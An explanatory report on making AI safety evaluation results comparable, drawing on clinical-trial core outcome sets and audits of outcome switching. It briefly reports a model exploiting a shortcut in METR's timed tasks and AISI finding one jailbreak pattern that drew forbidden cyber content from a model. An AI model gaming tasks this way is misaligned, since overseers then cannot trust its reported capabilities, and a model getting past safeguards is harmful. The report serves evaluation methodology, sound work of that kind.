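# Making AI safety evaluation results comparable across developers

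## What must match before two safety results can be compared

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models before release and publish the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card. Government institutes and independent research groups also run tests. Regulators, customers and other researchers use the results to judge whether a model is fit for release and whether it is riskier than a competitor's model or last year's.

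Evaluation results for different models often aren't comparable because each developer picks its own tasks, settings and ways of summarizing the results. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices in AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge" and asked for public comment on a draft guide.

Clinical trials had a similar problem. Researchers who tested treatments for the same disease measured different things, or measured the same thing in different ways, so doctors could not tell which treatment worked better. The main remedy has been the core outcome set, an agreed minimum list of what every trial in an area should measure and report. Such lists depend on a definition of what a single result must specify to be comparable with another.

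### Three kinds of test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as a cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests for cyberattack capability using "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that experts build with a chain of weaknesses. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to work its way along the chain by itself. The ranges that AISI described in mid-2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so success on them is weaker evidence that a model could attack a well-defended company.

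CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an explainer from a Washington think tank, calls a capability "dangerous" only if it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A high score alone does not show this. A tester who accepts this definition has to say whose path it is and which constraint the model weakens.

A safeguard test, also called a misuse evaluation, measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop a user from getting harmful help. Testers might take several hundred requests for help making a pathogen, disguise them with known tricks, and count how many get a useful answer from the model. Sometimes they look for a single trick that works across all the requests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that AISI's experts, attacking the safeguards of GPT-5.5, found one attack pattern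 that drew out forbidden cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with a model than with the tools they already have. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives an example from biology. One group of participants gets a leading model, a control group gets only web search, and both attempt specific steps of a protocol for synthesizing a pathogen. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups.

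*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions of "uplift" from leading organizations. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. AISI applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant a change in performance between model versions, with no human participants.

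According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually run capability evaluations before they add safeguards and safeguard tests afterwards. The order matters because a finished model that gives no useful answers about pathogens may either lack the knowledge or refuse to share it, and somebody may later find a way around a refusal.

Developers publish their own results in model reports, often alongside findings from outside testers such as the independent evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the role of outside testers as confirming the company's safety claims or adding evidence to them. AISI, which had studied more than 30 leading systems by late 2025, publishes many of its findings on its own blog, some of them jointly with CAISI, its US counterpart. OpenAI and AISI, for example, have each published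 figures on how good GPT-5.5 is at hacking, using different simulated networks.

### The five elements of an outcome

In trial methodology, an outcome is what a study measures and reports, specified fully enough that someone else could produce the same kind of number. Staff of ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register where researchers record what a trial will measure, gave an influential account of how much detail this takes. Their paper, *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2011), divides an outcome into four levels and also requires a time frame. *Outcomes in Cochrane Systematic Reviews Addressing Four Common Eye Conditions* (Saldanha, Dickersin and colleagues, 2014) treats the time point as a fifth element.

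Zarin and colleagues illustrated the levels with anxiety as the domain. The specific measurement is the instrument, such as the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale or the Beck Anxiety Inventory. The specific metric is the result recorded for each patient, for instance the final score or the change since the start of treatment. The method of aggregation combines the patients' results into one number, such as the mean change or the proportion of patients whose score fell by at least half. The time point is when researchers assess the patients, for example twelve weeks after the first dose.

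The choice of aggregation method can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose all patients start with the same anxiety score. Drug A lowers every patient's score by 40%, while drug B lowers it by 60% in half of the patients and by 10% in the others. Drug A is better by mean reduction (40% against 35%), but drug B is better by the proportion of patients whose score at least halved (50% against zero).

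A researcher who has not committed to an aggregation method in advance can look at the data and then choose the method that gives a flattering result. Zarin and colleagues worried about this. They checked 100 registered outcomes and found that 61 named only a domain or an instrument. According to *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (2026), the register's instructions now forbid investigators from entering a domain alone, such as "pain" or "depression", as the title of an outcome.

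Vagueness also prevents comparison when nobody intends to mislead readers. Saldanha and colleagues read the plans for 57 reviews of eye treatments and found all five elements in only 15 of 145 outcomes. One plan gave an outcome only as "Postoperative visual acuity", with no test (such as a Snellen chart, the familiar rows of shrinking letters), no time of measurement after the operation, and no indication of whether the result would be an average or a count of patients who saw well enough. So many plans had gaps like these that the researchers could not conclusively assess whether the outcomes were comparable.

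### The same elements in an AI test

The translation below is this report's own analogy, and it fits some of the five elements better than others. Its last two rows don't correspond to any element.

| Element | In a trial of an anxiety drug | In an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Anxiety | Risk area, such as cyberattack |
| Specific measurement | Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale | Task set |
| Specific metric | Each patient's change from baseline | What testers record for each run of each task |
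| Method of aggregation | Proportion of patients whose score halved | How testers combine runs and tasks |
| Time point | Twelve weeks | Budget and model version |
| None | None | Harness |
| None | None | Safeguards on or off |

A model can score very differently on two task sets in the same risk area. AISI has a suite of 95 hacking puzzles at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on the expert puzzles and 99% on the practitioner puzzles, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If one developer published the expert figure and another published the practitioner figure, two identical models would seem to be almost 28 percentage points apart.

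The format of the tasks matters too. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then asks again with four options: London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who can't answer the first question will get the second one right. Likewise, a model that can recognize the right answers on a multiple-choice virology test may not be able to supply them to somebody who needs them.

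The metric is what testers record each time the model attempts a task, such as whether it succeeded, what share of the steps it completed, or a grade. It includes the rule for what counts as success, which can change the result substantially. For example, METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human would need for them. METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited a shortcut in some of the successful runs. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting those runs.

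A model's output varies from run to run, so testers often give it the same task several times. They then have to combine the results of the runs on each task before they combine results across tasks. The main statistic in AISI's pre-release testing is pass@k, which AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the proportion of tasks that the model solved at least once in k runs. Other testers average over all runs.

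A model's average success rate can be much lower than its rate of succeeding at least once in several runs. If a model has probability p of solving a task on any one run, and the runs are independent, its probability of succeeding at least once in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 5%, the probability over ten runs is about 40%. So one tester could report 5% and another 40% for the same model on the same tasks, without either making a mistake. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the government institutes of nine countries and the European Union note that the choice of method affects what the test measures. They suggest mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

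The analogy is loosest for the time point, which in a trial fixes how long a treatment has had to work. The nearest equivalent for a model is its budget of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), attempts, time or money. According to OpenAI, when AISI raised the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. A score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* objects to single-number results because they don't show how much computing the tester allowed.

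METR (2026) observes that if a model's score flattens out early as spending increases, the raw score is fine given a reasonable amount of spending. If the score keeps climbing, the metric has to take spending into account, for example by reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attempt costs $50 and works one time in twenty, a success costs about $1,000 on average. Many criminals could afford that, although a 5% success rate sounds reassuring.

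The model version matters because a product name does not identify exactly which model an evaluator tested. Developers update their models, sometimes between the safety test and the release. The same underlying model may also have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it, so the International Network wants evaluators to record the provider as well as the version.

The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and retries. A language model only produces text, so the harness passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. It also manages what the model can still see when a task becomes too long to hold at once. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness used compaction, a way of preserving the relevant parts of earlier work, and OpenAI concludes that a harness without it would understate what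 some models can do.

Choosing a good harness is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance in a test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists other techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticize each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Developers have an incentive to put little effort into elicitation on dangerous-capability evaluations, because weak elicitation lowers the score and a low score makes the model look safer.

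The last thing that must match is whether safeguards were on. A test with safeguards on shows roughly what an ordinary user would get, while a test with them off shows what an attacker could get after bypassing them. McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, criticizes developers that publish only results with safeguards on, because the model then appears less dangerous than it might be once someone bypasses the safeguards.

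### Two developers report 40%

Suppose two developers each report that their model scored 40% on cyber tasks. A journalist would be wrong to conclude from these scores that the models are equally capable of hacking, and going through the elements that must match shows why.

Both developers call the domain "cyber", but Developer A means finding and exploiting flaws in single programs, while Developer B means attacking a company's whole network. A skilled attacker needs both abilities, though a model could easily be better at one.

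Developer A's task set has 100 puzzles. In each, the model must retrieve a string of text hidden in a vulnerable program. Developer B built ten simulated networks, each of which takes 20 steps to attack.

For each run, developer A records whether the model solved the puzzle. Developer B records the share of steps completed, so its 40% means that the model completed 8 of 20 steps on average. That model may never have finished an attack on any network, in which case its score on developer A's metric would have been zero.

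Developer A ran each puzzle ten times and counted it as solved if any run succeeded. Its model solved 40 puzzles. If it solved each of those in only one of the ten runs, it succeeded in 40 of 1,000 runs, or 4%. If it solved them in every run, it succeeded in 400 runs, or 40%. The published figure is consistent with any success rate per run from 4% to 40%. Developer B instead averaged the results of five runs on each network.

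Developer A allowed its model 2 million tokens per run, and developer B allowed 100 million. Developer A's model might have done much better with the larger budget, but nobody tested this. Developer A tested the model it released, while developer B tested a version from two months earlier and trained it further before release.

Developer A gave its model little more than a command line, while Developer B's engineers spent several weeks on a harness with compaction and automatic retries.

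Developer A left its safeguards on, while Developer B switched its own off. Developer A's model refused 25 of the 100 puzzles in every run, and the developer counted each refusal as a failure. Without safeguards, the model might have solved anywhere from 40 to 65 puzzles.

The two results don't show which model is more dangerous. Developer A measured how many small break-ins a customer could get the released product to carry out in ten tries with basic tools, while developer B measured how far an unprotected early version could get into a company network with expert help and generous limits.

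Matching only some of the elements is not enough to make two results comparable. Suppose developer B now runs developer A's 100 puzzles under the same pass@10 rule and solves 70, but keeps its own harness, larger budget and safeguards-off setting. The 30-point gap could come from a better model or from any of those three choices, and a reader could not separate these causes using the published figures.

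### What to measure, how to measure it and how to report it

Medicine tries to prevent this kind of confusion before trials begin by using core outcome sets. The COMET Initiative, which promotes these sets and keeps a database of them, defines one as "an agreed standardised set of outcomes" that researchers should measure and report, "as a minimum, in all clinical trials" in a particular area of health or health care. Experts, and often patients, agree on the contents through formal consensus methods.

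A group typically agrees on what to measure, which *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) calls the domain, before deciding how to define and measure each outcome. A core set can therefore exist for some time with agreed domains but without agreed instruments. If our two developers had agreed only that every model report must cover attacks on whole networks, developer A would have had to run a test that it skipped. But developer B could still have used its own ten networks and counted steps, while developer A built other networks and counted completed attacks.

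An agreement on how to measure would close that gap by specifying the networks, metric, aggregation method and budget, and whether safeguards should be on. Such an agreement is harder to reach and maintain, partly because a task set that suits this year's models may be too easy for next year's.

Developers can separately agree on how to report their evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for example, aims to make a developer disclose enough about an evaluation for outsiders to assess it. Under a rule like that, both developers could have kept their tests unchanged, but the journalist would have seen the 2 million tokens, the 25 refusals and the average of 8 steps out of 20, and would probably have written a different article. The mismatch would still have been there, but readers could have seen it. Of the three agreements, this one takes the least work because nobody has to change a test.

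There is disagreement about how closely test conditions should match, mainly over elicitation. The International Network holds that scoring should always be the same across models, but that prompts and settings need not be. A prompt that suits one model may work badly on another, and the resulting low score reveals little about what the second model could do. But if each developer tunes its own setup, any difference in scores partly reflects the engineers' skill.

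OpenAI bases the setup on the claim being tested. To show that one model outperforms another, testers need fixed tasks, scoring and budget, and either a shared harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance. To show how much a model can do at its strongest, they need the best credible setup, and if they compare two models that way, they should label the result as a comparison of systems. The first kind of claim is easier to defend when ranking models, but the second seems more important for judging risk because attackers will not restrict themselves to a standard harness.

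*About COMET*, from the COMET Initiative, explains that a core outcome set is a minimum and that researchers remain free to explore other outcomes. A developer could therefore report both its score under the common harness and budget and the higher score that its own engineers obtained.

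## What audits of clinical trials found about outcomes

The case for core outcome sets rests largely on audits, in which researchers compare documents from many clinical trials. Some auditors looked for outcome heterogeneity, meaning differences between studies of the same question in what they measured or how they measured it. Others looked for selective reporting, in which researchers choose which results to publish, or how to define them, after seeing them. Heterogeneity would be a problem even if every researcher were honest. It also makes selective reporting easier, because an unusual measure doesn't stand out in a field where many trials use their own.

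### Rating scales in schizophrenia trials

Most schizophrenia trials rely on rating scales, which turn symptoms or behavior into a score, because no blood test shows how ill a patient is. *Content and quality of 2000 controlled trials in schizophrenia over 50 years* (Thornley and Adams, 1998) surveyed the first 2,000 trials on the register of the Cochrane Schizophrenia Group, which collects trials for reviews of the evidence. Of these, 1,490 used rating scales. They used 640 different scales in total, 369 of which appeared only once. An abstract from the same survey, *50 Years of randomised controlled trials relevant to the care of schizophrenia*, reports 670 scales for 18 outcomes, or about 37 per outcome. This suggests that researchers disagreed much more about which scales to use than about which outcomes to measure.

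Thornley and Adams linked the number of scales to the size of the trials. The average trial had 65 participants. They calculated that a trial needed 150 people in each group to detect a 20% difference in clinically important improvement, and only 3% of trials were that large. A small trial is more likely to get a statistically significant result on a finely graded scale, even if no doctor uses the scale or knows what a two-point difference means for a patient.

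*Content and quality of 10,000 controlled trials in schizophrenia over 60 years* (Miyar and Adams, 2013) extended the survey and counted 2,194 scales. One trial in five introduced a new scale, often without validation. The number of new scales per trial had declined, but the reviewers, quoted in Psychiatric Times' *Reviewers Question Utility of Clinical Trials in Schizophrenia*, doubted that researchers had tired of inventing them.

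These counts probably overstate the problem somewhat. A scale that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared in hundreds of trials, so the totals don't show how often two trials used the same scale. Some variety is also legitimate, since measuring side effects requires different scales from measuring hallucinations.

Inconsistent outcome definitions have clearly prevented some comparisons between trials. *Caveat emptor*, a commentary on how trials report their results, describes a review of drugs for controlling inflammation after cataract surgery. The reviewers found 48 eligible trials but could not use any of them in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials into one estimate, because the trials had assessed and aggregated inflammation inconsistently.

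### 119 versions of one outcome

The most detailed audit of a single outcome is *Cherry-picking by trialists and meta-analysts can drive conclusions about intervention efficacy* (Mayo-Wilson, Li and colleagues, 2017). The researchers collected every document they could find on 21 trials of gabapentin for nerve pain and seven trials of quetiapine for depression in people with bipolar disorder. They had journal articles, conference abstracts, some data on individual patients, and some clinical study reports, the very long internal reports that drug companies write about their trials.

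*Caveat emptor*, which draws on the same project, counts the different outcomes in the 21 gabapentin trials for "pain intensity" about eight weeks into treatment. The team found 8 instruments, 2 metrics and 39 methods of aggregation, which the trials combined into 119 different outcomes. The trials also differed in which patients they analyzed (four options) and how they handled missing data (five options). Counting these choices as well, the team found 287 results.

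Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found that a meta-analysis could have chosen from 68 different results for pain in a single gabapentin trial, and from 98 for depression in a single quetiapine trial.

The researchers then tested how much the choice of result matters. They deliberately picked one result from each trial, combined these in a meta-analysis, and compared the most and least favorable combined results. They measured the effect as a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A negative number means less pain or depression on the drug.

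Gabapentin's estimated effect on pain was −0.45 (95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.27) with one choice of results and −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.12) with another. A doctor would conclude from the first analysis that the drug works and from the second that it probably doesn't, although both used the same trials. Quetiapine's estimated effect on depression ranged from −0.55 to −0.26, so the drug seemed to work either way, but the choice of results could halve the estimated benefit.

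Somebody would have to seek out those extremes. *Caveat emptor* puts the number of possible meta-analyses of pain at 34 trillion. Twelve trials with 13 or 14 usable results each would be enough to produce that many, because any result from one trial can be combined with any result from each of the others. To see the whole range of answers, the team had a computer draw one result at random from each trial, combine them, and repeat this 10,000 times. Most reviewers who chose carelessly but honestly would get answers well inside that range, but two of them could still get noticeably different answers without either breaking a rule.

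The same project provides some evidence about the effect of fixing an outcome's definition. *The Benefits and Challenges of Using Multiple Sources of Information* held the domain, instrument and time point constant and changed only which documents were used. The estimates for gabapentin in pain then ran from −0.46 to −0.31, reducing the spread from 0.39 to 0.15. Those for quetiapine in depression ran from −0.42 to −0.44, reducing the spread from 0.29 to 0.02. The team added documents in a set order and did not look for the most extreme estimates, so this was not a clean test of fixed definitions. Even so, much of the original spread probably came from differences in the definitions.

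Agreeing only on the domain would have achieved much less, because a core outcome set that listed only "pain" would have permitted all 119 versions. In *Evidence that multiplicity in outcome definitions could introduce selective outcome reporting*, Fusco, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues compared the internal clinical study reports with the public documents. The internal reports contained many more outcomes but usually no additional domains. The extra outcomes differed in the instrument, metric, aggregation method or time point.

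Although the trials had so many outcomes, they still seem to have missed some that mattered to patients. The team had worked with patients to list the domains most important to them. As far as it could tell, no gabapentin trial had measured how much pain interfered with daily life, and no quetiapine trial had measured admissions to psychiatric hospital.

### The arithmetic of picking the best result

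Suppose a drug has no effect and a trial measures ten independent outcomes. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which happens 5% of the time when there is no true effect. The chance that at least one of the ten outcomes is significant is about 40%, which is also the chance that a model with a 5% chance of solving a task solves it at least once in ten runs. On average, half of false positives make the drug look harmful, so the chance of at least one that favors the drug is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%.

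A researcher can also mislead readers with a result that isn't statistically significant, by reporting whichever outcome shows the largest benefit. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. If the drug has no effect, the largest of five independent estimates of benefit is on average 1.16 standard errors above zero, and the largest of ten is 1.54 above.

Picking the best of several outcomes exaggerates a drug's effect more in small trials. Miyar and Adams found that the median schizophrenia trial had 60 participants. With 30 people in each group, the standard error of a standardized mean difference is about 0.26, so picking the best of ten outcomes would make a useless drug appear to have an average effect of about 0.40. With 100 people in each group, the apparent effect would be about 0.22.

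Combining trials does not remove this error. If twenty trials with 60 people each report the best of ten outcomes, a meta-analysis will still estimate the effect at about 0.40, now with a margin of error of only about 0.11. Pooling cancels chance errors when they vary in direction, but reporting the best outcome shifts every trial's result the same way.

Real outcomes are rarely independent, because they are all measured in the same patients. Patients who do well on one pain scale will usually do well on another. This shrinks the gain from choosing the best result. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, the average for the best result is the figure for independent outcomes multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Chance error shared by all the outcomes moves them together, so a researcher gains nothing from it by switching among them.

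| Correlation between outcomes | Chance that at least one of ten has p < 0.05 | Best of five, in standard errors above zero | Best of ten, in standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.16 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The figures assume normally distributed estimates with equal standard errors. Different versions of "pain at eight weeks" presumably correlate strongly, so 68 results give a researcher much less freedom to pick a favorable one than 68 unrelated outcomes would. But even at a correlation of 0.8, the best of the 68 averages just over one standard error above zero.

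An AI developer that wants a model to look safe could make several estimates of a dangerous capability and report only the lowest. The lowest of ten independent estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value.

### Whether researchers do pick favorable results

To find out whether researchers use this freedom, an auditor needs to know what they originally planned. Researchers must submit a protocol, the written plan of a trial, to an ethics committee for approval. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) used the files of two Danish committees to compare protocols with published articles. It covered the 102 randomized trials approved in 1994 and 1995 for which the auditors found published articles. These trials had 3,736 outcomes, with a median of 27 per trial.

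In the median trial, half of the efficacy outcomes and 65% of the outcomes concerning harm to patients were either missing from the articles or reported in too little detail for a meta-analysis. The odds that an article fully reported an efficacy outcome were 2.4 times as high if the result was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0). For example, if researchers fully reported half of their nonsignificant outcomes, an odds ratio of 2.4 would mean that they fully reported about 71% of the significant ones. For harm outcomes the odds ratio was 4.7, but only 18 trials had enough variation to contribute to that estimate, and its confidence interval ran from 1.8 to 12.0.

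Chan and colleagues also checked the primary outcome, which researchers are supposed to name in advance as the main test of the treatment. Of the 82 trials that named one in the protocol or the article, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy between the two. The article demoted a planned primary outcome in 26 trials and omitted one in 20. It promoted a lesser outcome to primary in 12 trials and introduced a primary outcome absent from the protocol in 11. Some trials had more than one of these discrepancies.

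*Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* collected the earlier audits, which found that 40% to 62% of studies had changed, introduced or omitted a primary outcome. Chan and colleagues' result is at the top of that range.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared journal articles with reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 went unpublished, 11 appeared in articles that, in the auditors' opinion, made them look positive, and 3 were published as not positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA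 had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

In all 11 misleading articles, the planned primary outcome had shown no significant effect. Nine articles left it out, and two gave more prominence to another result. Few of the articles said which outcome was primary, so the auditors used some judgment and treated the first comparison between drug and placebo in the results as primary.

The average effect of the drugs was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the full FDA data, an inflation of about a third. In the FDA data, the trials that reached journals had an average effect of 0.37. So the unpublished trials account for roughly 0.06 of the difference, and the way the articles reported the published trials accounts for roughly 0.04. An agreed list of outcomes could only have reduced the 0.04 that came from reporting, since it would not have made anyone publish a failed trial.

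Both of these audits depended on files that most reviewers never see. In the ORBIT study, researchers instead tried to detect selective reporting from the published record. They examined 283 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of the evidence on a treatment, and looked for trials that should have had data on a review's primary outcome but didn't report any. *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review*, a tutorial based on the study, describes the nine-point system they developed to classify these gaps. They strongly suspected selective reporting in at least one trial in 34% of the reviews.

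The ORBIT researchers then estimated how the missing data would have changed the results. Of 42 meta-analyses with a statistically significant result, 8 were no longer significant after the adjustment, and 11 had overstated the effect by at least 20%. These figures are less certain than Turner's because they rest on inferences about unseen data. When the researchers checked their classifications against the answers of 62 trialists, they had caught 88% of the cases of selective reporting but had also wrongly suspected it in about a fifth of the cases where it had not occurred.

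By 2015 many journals had rules against misreporting outcomes. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether the rules worked. They chose five leading journals that endorsed CONSORT, a guideline under which authors should define their outcomes completely and in advance. They compared every new trial in those journals with its protocol or registry entry, and sent the journal a correction letter whenever the two did not match. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that in 67 trials from October 2015 to January 2016, the articles left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosure, an average of more than five of each per trial. Goldacre and colleagues classed 58 of the trials as misreported.

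COMPare's figure of 87% of trials does not show that reporting had deteriorated since the Danish trials of the 1990s, because the two audits covered different outcomes. Chan and colleagues' 62% covers only primary outcomes, while COMPare's figure covers all outcomes, and a trial with thirty outcomes has many more chances for a discrepancy.

### What made the audits possible

Every audit that caught a switched outcome relied on a record that the researchers had made before they knew the results and could not change unnoticed. Chan and colleagues used ethics committees' files. Turner and colleagues used reviews from the FDA, whose rules are unusually strict. A company that wants FDA approval must register every trial it intends to rely on, specify its methods of analysis in advance, and hand over the raw data, which the agency's statisticians analyze again. *The cumulative effect of reporting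 and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended their work on antidepressants to 105 trials and found ten negative trials that had been published as positive, which nobody could have detected without the FDA's reviews.

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues obtained internal company documents because of lawsuits. Pfizer, which makes gabapentin, gave them nothing further when asked, and AstraZeneca, which makes quetiapine, declined to provide more. In the talk *Cherry picking results*, Mayo-Wilson counted 1,230 results in four outcome domains of the gabapentin trials, of which only 305 had appeared in public sources.

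Public registration makes it easier for outsiders to check whether researchers switched outcomes. Researchers enter a trial in a register such as ClinicalTrials.gov before they enroll patients, so anyone can later compare the entry with the article. *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols*, a study of cancer trials, recounts that journals made registration a condition of publication and that leading journals began to require protocols as well between 2009 and 2011. Comparisons of registered and published outcomes continued to find many switches. Registration makes a switch detectable, but someone still has to compare the entry with the article, which the COMPare team had to do by hand. Researchers can also edit their entries, and although the register archives the old versions, readers easily overlook them.

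A vague entry makes the check useless, and most of the registered outcomes that ClinicalTrials.gov staff examined were vague. A researcher who registered "pain" could publish any of the 119 versions, and an auditor would record a match.

Researchers can analyze even a completely defined outcome in different ways. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* cites a 2008 audit which found that 25 of 42 trials had analyzed the primary outcome differently from the protocol without acknowledging the change. *Caveat emptor* therefore recommends that researchers also publish a dated statistical analysis plan before the first patient enters the trial.

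### What the audits cannot show

The audits give little evidence of whether trialists meant to mislead. When Chan and colleagues asked trialists whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 42 of the 49 who replied said no, but the documents showed unreported outcomes in all 42 cases. Some may have lied, but others may have forgotten what they planned years earlier or not thought of a minor measurement as an outcome. When asked later why they had left out efficacy outcomes, trialists most often mentioned lack of space, lack of clinical importance and lack of statistical significance. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* reports the same three reasons from another survey. Only the last is an admission of selective reporting, though a researcher might well judge an outcome unimportant because the trial showed no effect on it.

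Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had failed to submit their negative trials or journals had rejected them. The literature misleads a reader choosing a drug equally in either case, but the right remedy depends on the cause, because a rule for authors will not change what editors accept.

An auditor who compares a protocol with the published article can see that an outcome changed, but usually not when. This matters because a change made before anyone has seen the data is harmless and sometimes wise, for instance if a better instrument becomes available. The Danish researchers could record such changes in formal amendments, but only 7 of the 102 trials had filed one that involved outcomes, and only 2 of those concerned a primary outcome.

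Finally, comparing a trial's report with its plan cannot reveal problems in the plan itself. Thornley and Adams noticed that trials often compared newer schizophrenia drugs with haloperidol, an old drug with side effects so severe that almost any alternative would look tolerable. A company could register such a trial in full, report every outcome as planned and pass all of these audits.

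## What audits of AI developers' safety reports found

Auditors of AI safety reports usually have only the report. They can compare it with other developers' reports and check whether it gives the details a reader needs, but they can rarely find out which tests the developer planned or which results it left out. Auditors of clinical trials could check for such omissions by comparing a published article with a plan that the researchers had filed before they saw any results.

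### OpenAI and Anthropic side by side

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released models they called their strongest yet at cyber tasks. The table below shows what the two companies tested and how they rated the results. OpenAI's entries come mainly from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). The safeguard settings come from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity group. Anthropic's entries come from its June report on Claude Mythos 5 and its later report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. As the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains, these last two are the same model, but Fable has added classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous content.

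| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests used on both companies' models | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | ExploitBench, ExploitGym |
| Other cyber tests | FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench, Atomic Challenges, attacks on a hardened operating system | OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 |
| Lower chemical and biological threshold | High: a novice pursuing a known pathogen | CB-1: synthesis of non-novel weapons |
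| Upper chemical and biological threshold | Critical: an expert pursuing a novel pathogen | CB-2: synthesis of novel weapons |
| Chemical and biological rating | High (GPT-6.2 Astra) | CB-1 (Mythos 5) |
| Safeguard settings | Classifiers off; all biological safeguards off; as released | Mythos 5.1; the same model with added classifiers (Fable 5.1) |

Developers could in principle compare their models directly on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. ExploitGym is more useful for comparison because a better model could not score higher than Astra on ExploitBench. But a rival model that scored 50% on ExploitGym might not be better at hacking if its developer had used a different budget, harness or safeguard settings.

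The chemical and biological thresholds look more alike than the cyber tests. Both companies separate help with known weapons from help with new ones, but OpenAI's short descriptions also specify who is getting the help. Anthropic left Mythos 5 at CB-1 even though it judged that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model that mainly helps experts work with known pathogens fits the description of CB-1, but it isn't obvious where OpenAI would put it, because OpenAI's lower level describes a novice and its upper level describes a novel pathogen.

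The ratings are also coarse. Anthropic said the decision to rate Mythos 5 below CB-2 was much less clear than it had been for earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thought GPT-6.2 Astra probably didn't belong in OpenAI's Critical category for biology but was not confident. Both models may be near the top of their bands, and the ratings can't show which is closer.

OpenAI uses one set of biology tests for its High threshold and another for Critical. Other developers can't easily repeat some of the newer tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test relies on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not made public. Keeping these results private keeps the answers out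 of training data, but Anthropic cannot run Bio-Probe on its own models unless OpenAI shares it.

### Comparisons within one company's reports

OpenAI warns that scores from its different reports are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders, datasets and tests change. It therefore includes figures for some older models in each new report, though these may come from later versions of the models than the ones it first released.

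Even a comparison within one table can mislead. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused more of them than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did. But the attacker models that produced the prompts had instructions to beat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI notes that lower scores for the older models are to be expected.

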